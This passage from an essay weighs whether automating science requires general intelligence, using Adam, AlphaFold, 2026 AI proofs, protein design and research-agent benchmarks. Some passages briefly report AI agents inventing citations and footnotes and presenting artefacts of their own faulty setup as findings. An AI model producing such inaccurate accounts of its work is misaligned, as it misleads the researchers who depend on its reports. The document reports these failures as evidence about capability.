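King and colleagues describe the knowledge Adam discovered as modest but not trivial, in reply to the possible objection that it was already implicit in the way people set up the problem. That seems right, because nobody knew which hypotheses were true until Adam did the experiments. However, the set-up limited Adam to hypotheses of the form "this gene carries the instructions for this enzyme". With 1,200 genes and 13 enzymes, there are 15,600 of these.

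The researchers later used Adam's measurements to compare how fast the strains grew, and found that most strains with a missing gene grew slightly faster than normal yeast. This casts doubt on the common assumption that normal yeast grows as fast as it can. The result is arguably more surprising than anything Adam was looking for, but people had to think of making the comparison.

King's group later built Eve, which runs the same kind of cycle as Adam to search for drugs against malaria and other diseases. But people had to choose this new field and design a new robot for it.

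### AlphaFold and the shape of proteins

AlphaFold2 solved a much bigger problem than Adam did. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists had been trying for about half a century to predict shapes from the sequence of amino acids. In an international contest in 2020, AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins about as accurately as experiments do. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The system has no general ability and can't read a sentence or suggest an experiment.

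AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to one alone would spoil the fit. A neural network trained on known protein shapes turns many clues like this into a position for every atom.

Three things made it possible to specify the problem precisely enough for this to work:

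- A shared database. Since 1971 biologists had been putting the shapes they found by experiment into the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020. Each one was an example of a right answer.
- A clear score. The usual score is based on how many of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is their average, about 84. AlphaFold2's median score in the contest was 92.4.
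- A blind contest. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Nobody can adjust a program to fit answers they haven't seen.

Scientists also needed a reason to think that the sequence contained enough information to determine a protein's shape. By the early 1960s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had given them one by unfolding a small protein and finding that it could refold correctly on its own.

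AlphaFold2 is probably the best evidence for the bounded-skills view. It shows that a scientific problem can be important and resist experts for decades, yet be solved without general intelligence. But AlphaFold2 relied on a database of 170,000 protein structures that other people had determined by experiment over half a century. Few fields have anything comparable. For example, no database of that size explains why antibiotics stopped working in individual hospitals.

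AlphaFold2 also predicts only a protein's final shape. The OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* notes that the AlphaFold systems have not explained much about how proteins fold. It warns that funders may spend less on basic research in molecular dynamics, the study of how molecules move, if they regard protein folding as solved.

### Purpose-built systems in 2026

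Purpose-built systems are now ordinary scientific tools. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a forecasting system trained on past weather alongside its older physics-based model. As with AlphaFold2, people had decades of data and an agreed way to score predictions in both cases.

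General-purpose models can now do some of these tasks too, such as designing proteins. But purpose-built systems had already done them, so the tasks don't require general-purpose AI.

In his *Scientific American* article, about two years after the Adam results, King expected that robot scientists capable of good research would probably be easier to build than machines that could interact socially with people, because people try to deceive each other and the physical world doesn't. Yet by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, often in ordinary conversation, and laboratories still needed scientists. Reed's point about data may partly explain this, since the internet is full of conversation but has no comparable record of how scientists decide what to do next.

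### From the parts to the whole

The OECD essay argues that scientific problems are restricted in scope, so an AI system working on one doesn't need to know about vegetables or politics. That was true of Adam, but only because people had already chosen the problem and the facts that mattered to it. Before they choose, it is hard to say what a scientist can safely ignore. Mendel, for example, needed to know about vegetables, because he worked out the laws of heredity by growing peas. On science as a whole, the essay says that a machine capable of Nobel-level research would have to be much more general than a chess program, but that it isn't clear whether it would have to be as general as AGI.

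*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) argues that scientific discovery is made up of many activities, none of which takes a special kind of thinking. Scientists design experiments, collect data, invent instruments, find patterns, form theories and test them. Purpose-built systems have done several of these, so not every part of research needs general intelligence. DENDRAL proposed structures, BACON found formulas and introduced specific heat, and Adam chose its own experiments within a set format.

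Some parts of science may still need general intelligence, even though narrow programs have made discoveries without it. Researchers picked problems that they already knew how to specify, so the successes are not a random sample of scientific work. If research had twenty kinds of step and narrow systems could never do one of them, the record would look much as it does now, with repeated successes and people still doing the remaining work. In nearly all of these cases, that work included formulating the problem.

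Joining the systems together would not fill that gap by itself. If engineers wanted to feed Adam's 26,495 growth curves into BACON, somebody would have to decide which numbers to take from each curve. BACON needs columns of numbers, and a growth curve can supply many, such as the fastest rate of growth, the delay before growth starts or the final amount of yeast.

A defender of the bounded-skills view could reply that a program can try them all, since the data already exist and the calculations take very little computing time. That would probably have turned up the strains that grew faster than normal yeast, along with many other patterns, most of them unimportant. To pick out the fast-growing strains as important, a system would have to know that biologists commonly assumed normal yeast grows as fast as it can. Adam's model of metabolism didn't include that assumption, but a language model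 trained on biology papers might well have learned it.

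## Records of general-purpose models doing research

A language model that had learned what biologists assume about yeast would probably also know something about tax law and cooking. Many of the AI systems that made scientific news in 2026 are general-purpose models like this. Their records can help us judge whether a system can produce great scientific results while lacking other abilities, and whether the systems that produce such results are specialists or generalists.

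A dissociation would give a positive answer to the first question. This is a case in which one ability is present and another is absent, so the first can't need the second. Psychologists look for dissociations in people with brain damage. After surgery in 1953, a patient known as H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days without remembering that he had practised, so learning that skill doesn't need the kind of memory he had lost. Similarly, a machine that did excellent research in every field but couldn't plan a wedding would show that research doesn't need the ability to plan weddings.

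### The AI Scientist, stage by stage

The AI Scientist handles whole projects in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. As Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) explains, it assigns several large models to different roles, such as proposing ideas, writing code and checking the figures. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe four phases:

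1. Ideas. A person names an area of machine learning. The system builds up a collection of research ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiments. It searches a database of papers and drops any idea that is too close to published work.
2. Experiments. The system writes a basic program to try out the idea, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It tries several versions at each stage and carries the best one forward. In a simpler variant, people supply the starting code.
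3. Writing. The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs, and looks for related papers over 20 rounds of searching.
4. Review. A component called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the highest-scoring paper, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

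The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Three papers are also too few to show much about the system's usual quality. If each had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one got in.

People chose among the system's outputs at every stage, though they did not edit the papers. They picked the final three by checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code tested the idea and that the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues argue that choosing at each stage only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true, but someone would still have had to pick out those three, and checking whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to test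 is an important part of science.

The Automated Reviewer could in principle take over the choosing. On papers published after its model's training data ended, its balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of how often it accepts papers the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers the conference rejected. Human reviewers in an earlier study at another conference also scored 66%, but they wrongly rejected 52% of the good papers and wrongly accepted 17% of the bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer wrongly rejected 17% and wrongly accepted 52%. A laboratory that relied on it to filter its own papers would let through about half of those it ought to discard.

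Yamada and colleagues list other weaknesses, including naive ideas, code that doesn't carry out the main idea, and invented citations. They also say it's unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas resembling the great conceptual leaps of science. Some of these weaknesses may have lessened, since the models in the 2025 test are now old and the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models.

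The AI Scientist's record doesn't show a dissociation, because its papers were not great science and nobody has shown that it lacks abilities outside research. The record does bear on the second question. Like Drexler's services, the system has a separate role for each task, but general-purpose models fill the roles. Adam ran its cycle of experiments without such models, but it couldn't read or write a paper. This is only modest support for the generality view, because a general-purpose model may simply have been the cheapest way to fill each role.

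### The proofs of October and November 2026

AI systems have done best in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first in the run of famous results to May, when an OpenAI language model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof about fluid flow followed in September, and OpenAI released 706 results at once in October.

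On 18 October 2026 OpenAI obtained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension from its models. The conjecture concerns waves that focus, as light does under a magnifying glass. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that even the most extreme focusing is brief, so that waves are far less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one. Three mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019. By the day after it obtained the general proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a shape can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

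In the same release, OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no method can solve a certain NP-complete problem in much less than exponential time. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. So the models have overturned something most experts believed, as well as confirming what they expected.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is a thousand when the limit is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some that are easy to describe, lie on one line.

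In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it did prove that a larger share of the zeta function's zeros lies on the critical line than anyone had proved before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

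### What people did for the proofs

In both cases, people had posed the problem long before and had stated exactly what would count as an answer. Battleday and Gershman would therefore class both problems as "easy", no matter how hard they were to solve.

Alpöge chose the problem and also guided the work on it. By his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier case and then steered towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that the model could have chosen that route alone. The local smoothing proof is better evidence of what models can do by themselves, because OpenAI published it as its models had written it.

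Writing a long proof requires posing new problems along the way. Finding the auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof was a small piece of problem formulation, because nobody had asked for the equation. But its value was easy to judge by whether it led to a proof. Sogge had no such test in 1991, when he decided that the focusing of waves deserved a conjecture. The models have shown that they can formulate problems that serve a given goal, but this doesn't show that they can choose the goal.

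People also had work to do afterwards. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Someone then has to work out what mathematicians can learn from the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI is about 900 pages, and mathematicians are still checking it.

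OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. If science has to produce human understanding, as Heidari and Mohseni think, the proofs in them are unfinished science. If it only has to produce discoveries, the proofs are finished, and other machines can already build on them, because a theorem in Lean can serve as a step in the next proof.

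### Whether the proofs joined distant fields

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. If he was right about the connection, the proof may contain the kind of analogy that is supposed to require a general mind. But nobody can tell yet, because mathematicians are still trying to extract the main ideas from the code. Alpöge's account of bringing two ideas together could describe such an analogy, but it would fit ideas from neighbouring areas equally well.

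The local smoothing proof seems less like a combination of distant ideas. The conjecture is about waves, which mathematicians already describe with differential equations, and the new idea was another differential equation. Even two remote parts of mathematics would be closer to each other than Malthus's essay on population is to the origin of species. So these proofs do little to support or weaken the argument from distant analogies.

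These results are at least a partial answer to the question about specialists. Claude is a general-purpose model, and a language model also settled Erdős's conjecture. Neither is a specialist like AlphaFold. Everything Claude learned about cooking and tax law may have been useless for number theory, and a model trained on mathematics alone could have done as well. We can't tell from the Riemann proof, because Claude's training included mathematics and those other subjects.

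### Protein design

Protein design allows a closer comparison between general-purpose and specialized systems, because specialized systems already design proteins. One is RFdiffusion, a neural network that generates protein shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can also design proteins, by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

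In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five target proteins. The company Onava made 322 of the designs and found that 35, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the number of successes for each target, which ranged from 1 to 18.

GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of a general-purpose model working with specialised ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) points out that RFdiffusion's developers reported 19% in their original paper, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

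In the second test, the models wrote sequences themselves. They redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their targets. They also rewrote fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 (66%) still worked. These rates are much higher than in the first test, probably in part because the models started from antibodies that already bound their targets.

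OpenAI also tested protein design on a computer. An unreleased research model succeeded 43.7% of the time at designing a protein around a fixed piece, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. The models remained weak at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models' written reasoning suggests they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Broad knowledge may therefore help a model design proteins, but RFdiffusion designs them without it. This case supports the bounded-skills view more clearly than any other here, but only for protein design. People chose the targets and made the molecules, and someone still has to find out whether the new proteins are stable, safe and useful.

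General-purpose models have a different advantage, which is that one model can do many kinds of task. OpenAI tested its models on 14 kinds of protein task, including predicting how drug molecules attach and which mutations make a protein less stable. Specialized models could do the same tasks, but engineers would have to build them and decide when to use each one, so the advantage may only be lower cost, as in Barnett's example.

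### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is a better guide to ordinary work than these famous results. It estimates how often the company's coding agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. The table shows the estimated share they completed without help, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

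| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs a finished model for its users.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers presumably keep the jobs they expect an agent to do badly, so the rates for all research tasks would probably be lower. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October, and OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. If researchers handed over harder jobs as they came to trust the agents, the agents improved more than the table shows.

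The agents were good at watching training runs, which takes some of what O\*NET calls problem sensitivity, but bad at writing serving code, which is much more technical. This doesn't fit a simple version of the generality view, on which machines should manage technical work and fail at tasks that need a general ability to notice problems. The agents may have done badly at serving code because it has to fit a company's own hardware and software, which a model can learn little about from public text. If so, the cause was the shortage of data that Reed describes, not the lack of a general ability.

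An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows that people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company said it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

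The September report also classified the agents' output by type of work, and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that agents can't plan research. Deciding to run an experiment may take one paragraph, while the code for it takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all the planning. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or are responsible for the result.

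### From single tasks to whole projects

Agents do much worse on whole projects than on single tasks. *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (Scientific American, October 2025) describes a study in which 57 AI agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time. Those agents are now out of date, but the gap is still informative.

A defender of the generality view might say that whole projects need something extra, such as the ability to see how the parts fit together. Compounding errors could also explain the gap. If a project has 13 steps and an agent has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 13 right about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed about 77% of the time. By the same reasoning, an agent that completes 46% of its tasks would complete five in a row only about 2% of the time.

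Real steps are not independent, since an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, or make an early mistake that ruins everything after it. But the calculation shows that a low success rate on projects doesn't necessarily mean an ability is missing, because slightly better versions of the same bounded skills might be enough.

### Two readings of an uneven record

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, the last day of the period in which the company's agents completed only a quarter of their serving-code tasks. A month later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models still fall short of the research group Epoch AI's standard on its staff's everyday work. A human mathematician who could prove the local smoothing conjecture would normally be able to learn a job that takes an engineer an afternoon.

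The bounded-skills view explains this by treating solving famous problems and doing routine research as separate skills that people happen to acquire together. Williams considers a more extreme case, in which AI models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. He thinks this is possible, but that the Riemann proof could also be a sign of a much more general intelligence.

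The records don't quite establish a dissociation, though. H.M. was one person with both the skill and the deficit, but here they come from different systems. Claude helped with the Riemann proof, while the 25% success rate is for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's own proofs and agents are a closer match, but the company may have used different models for each, or given the proofs far more computing power. And agents that succeed 25% of the time do have the ability, even if it is unreliable.

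Differences in how easily attempts can be checked could also explain some of the unevenness. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a better than 99% chance of including at least one correct proof, and Lean can find it without anybody reading the rest. A researcher who wants serving code by the evening usually needs the first or second attempt to work. So a model with the same modest success rate per attempt at both tasks could seem brilliant at proofs and poor at writing serving code.

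Even a complete dissociation between these two abilities would only partly support the bounded-skills view. It would show that one very hard piece of science can be separated from the rest, but a machine that can't do routine research work can't fully automate science. A counterexample to the necessity claim would have to be a machine that lacks only abilities from outside research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

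Most of the systems that solved the famous problems, wrote whole papers and took on a wide range of protein tasks were broad models. On the generality view, broad training may be why they could do so much, and their failures at routine work show that they are not yet general enough. But these models are not AGI on the ordinary definition, so even on this view the hardest proofs in the record did not require AGI, at least when an expert guided the work or someone else had posed the problem.

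Solving a problem is also much less than carrying out a research programme, in which each answer changes what is worth asking next. For 167 years, mathematicians who failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis found other questions in it and wrote hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if it were true. On a smaller scale, Claude's failed attempt in August produced unexpected progress on a related problem. A model that could decide for itself which of those related problems to take up, and keep choosing well for years, would be doing the part of mathematics that the proofs of 2026 left to people.

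## Controlled tests of research ability in AI systems

A record of successes doesn't reliably show why a system does well at one kind of work and badly at another, because people choose which tasks to hand over, as OpenAI's researchers did, and give more help with some than with others. In a controlled test, researchers fix the tasks, the help and the scoring in advance. If research skills are separable, some of these tests should show a model that has one skill and lacks another.

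### Physics calculations with a definite answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need much longer. Some problems came from the experts' own notes. More often, an expert took a calculation from a recent paper and changed part of it, so that nobody could look up the new answer or guess it from the old one.

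In one problem, the published calculation was for a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the agent had to do it for four dimensions. It had to recognise the subject from a terse question, find the paper, adapt the equations and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they are ill-behaved. The problem took one of the paper's authors about a day.

The agents got no hints. A program compared their final answers with the experts' answers, which were nearly all numbers. Each agent tried every problem once with web search and once without.

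| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. The small difference between the columns suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, because many of the problems require formulas that a person would have to look up.

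Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right. The experts presumably rechecked only the problems where their answers differed from the model's, so they would have missed any where both gave the same wrong answer, but there can't have been many of those.

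The one problem that no agent solved gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Its wording is slightly loose, and the solution has to depart from it a little. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers often have to work back from imprecise data to the physics behind them. Of the 50 problems, it probably comes closest to testing problem formulation, though a single problem is weak evidence.

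This test begins only after physicists have built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are not good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

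Skill can also vary from one field of physics to the next. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce and extend published work in theoretical physics. On the seven quantum physics tasks in its "Discover" part, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36 out of 39 points and Qwen3.7-Max scored 35. On the seven astrophysics tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 out of 31 and Qwen3.7-Max only 10. Seven tasks per field is a small sample, and two complete failures account for nearly half of the points that Qwen3.7-Max lost. But the result suggests that even a general-purpose model, like a human specialist, can be good at research tasks in one field and bad at similar tasks in a related field.

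### Six days and $3,000 for an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no answer to check against. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

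One question was about the personas language models can take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data a model is seeing differ from the data it started with, as when a hospital begins to treat a different kind of patient. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credit for experiments on rented computers.

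The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had done all of the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and debugged rented machines that kept crashing, even though 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

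The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It had tested them on small or artificial datasets, so the failures were weak evidence against them. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, instead of designing a better test or starting again. Viet Nguyen, the human author who reviewed the paper, called the argument a "proof by example".

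An AI reviewer had already given the agent the same criticism, that the failure of six hand-designed measures doesn't establish that no measure would work. The agents got many rounds of such reviews and usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. So these systems could apparently find a flaw in a study without being able to repair it, which would mean that the two research skills are separate. Kirgis and colleagues are careful about this because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, which could mean either that it recognised bad work or that it rejects everything.

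Other failures had little to do with ideas. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers also ran over the conference's nine-page limit, although the agents had been told about it. A second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, spent its whole budget in just over two days. It found better data than the first agent had but still produced no new method.

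The evidence comes from two questions in one field. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favourite approaches. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The papers were bad enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected them too, but stronger models have come out since, and the test can't show how often they would do better.

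### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. People grade the output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in October with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

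In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

The word "any" makes the result sound worse than it is, because Epoch AI can remove tasks from the list once models can do them. The list will therefore tend to contain only tasks that models fail. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task, since Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

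The failures are more informative than the totals. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models, although its own experimental setup had caused them.

Defenders of the generality view expect this sort of mistake, in which the agent doesn't notice that something about the set-up is wrong. But a short program could catch it by counting the blank answers and checking whether the runs had hit the limit, and any laboratory that had made the mistake once would add such a check. The generality view is right only if such mistakes are endless and too varied for any list of checks to catch. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which is compatible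 with this condition but doesn't establish it.

### Better designs, but seldom better questions

The physics test and the $3,000 test used different models, fields and graders, so their results could differ for several reasons. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) kept more of these constant by comparing the newest models with the published work of one leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

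This is the most direct sign in any of these tests that skill at solving problems can be separate from skill at posing them, as Battleday and Gershman would expect. The result is less striking than it sounds, though, because a model that chose questions exactly as good as a leading scholar's would still have failed to choose better ones, as would nearly every human political scientist. It is also easier to improve on the design of a finished study, because other researchers have had time to find its weaknesses, than to improve on a question that became well known because it was good.

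Even a model that can clearly design studies but can't choose questions would not refute the necessity claim, because choosing questions is part of research. It would be another example of partial automation.

### Three explanations for failure on open-ended work

Models do worse when nobody has specified the answer in advance, and there are at least three possible reasons. They may lack some general ability that open-ended work needs, they may have had too little practice at such work, or the graders may be marking down work that isn't to their taste. Only the first would support the generality view.

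Taste probably explains some of the low marks. Epoch AI's graders disliked a graph by Fable 5.1 that crammed in too much information, but another organisation might have been happy with it. Leaving budget unspent, exceeding the page limit and reporting a faulty experiment as a finding are not matters of taste.

Practice is a better explanation. Developers can train a model on a huge number of mathematical problems because a program can mark the answers, but no such program exists for research questions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes this argument about writing articles. It is hard to say what makes one article better than another, so it is hard to measure improvement and train for it. This is a version of Reed's claim that AI systems become good at what they get to practise.

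The same essay describes a failure that open-endedness can't explain. In February 2026 its writer asked two agents to copy a finished article from one website's editor to another's, a task that requires no taste or originality and usually takes him about two hours. One agent couldn't copy and paste the whole text, and the other moved the text but made up the footnotes. Those agents are now old, but their failure is easier to explain by a lack of practice at using a mouse and a browser than by a lack of deep understanding.

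The main evidence for a missing general ability is that the failures were so similar. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked on two quite different questions, and a second model repeated most of the mistakes. The agents gave up on ideas too early, didn't start again when reviews were bad and lost track of their instructions. These mistakes aren't specific to machine learning, or even to research. However, developers train their models in similar ways, so a shared gap in training would produce the same pattern.

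Engineers can also try to supply the missing ability with external rules. After their earlier trials, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to change the agents' set-up to prevent the failures they had seen, but its changes didn't seem to address the main problems. The team also forbade the agents to start writing in the first 48 hours unless an AI assistant judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed themselves too early. This is slight evidence against the idea that a few simple programs could supply the missing ability, but it comes from a small effort by one team. However, a similar set-up with an older model had earlier built and released a phone app by itself, so agents can keep a long project going when it is clear what a finished product looks like.

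### Whether scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to performance in all of them. If AI models showed the same pattern, it might look like support for the generality view, because research skills would seem to depend on one underlying ability.

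In the simplest model of this kind, a system's score on test *j* is *a*ⱼ*g* plus a part specific to that test, where *a*ⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on the general factor *g*. If the scores and *g* are standardized and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is *a*ⱼ*a*ₖ. Two tests with *a* = 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor: models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had earlier analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the scores better than one. They interpreted the three as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Most of the models in both studies are now obsolete, and the tests had short, checkable answers, so neither study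 shows whether models that score higher on such tests are also better at choosing research questions.

A shared factor also wouldn't show that one skill needs another. Households with a dishwasher are more likely to have a car because richer households can afford both, but a dishwasher works without a car. Similarly, a company with more computing power and data can train a model that is better at most things. The correlation also depends on which systems are in the sample. AlphaFold2 and a chess engine would each score at the top of one test and at the bottom of all the others, and a sample full of such systems would have almost no general factor.

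A strong factor would support the forecast that, if general-purpose models keep improving at everything together, the first one that can do all of science will probably be able to do most other things too, even if science doesn't strictly require those other abilities. Barnett's argument about cost reaches the same kind of conclusion and has the same limit.

The factor also leaves a good deal unexplained among the best models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate figures for software, where Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The newer versions of the two models roughly tie on the index but were 17 points apart on the tasks that Hong reports. Fable 5.2 seems to have an advantage that matters for everyday research work, and the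 index mostly doesn't capture it.

### Training on one skill and testing another

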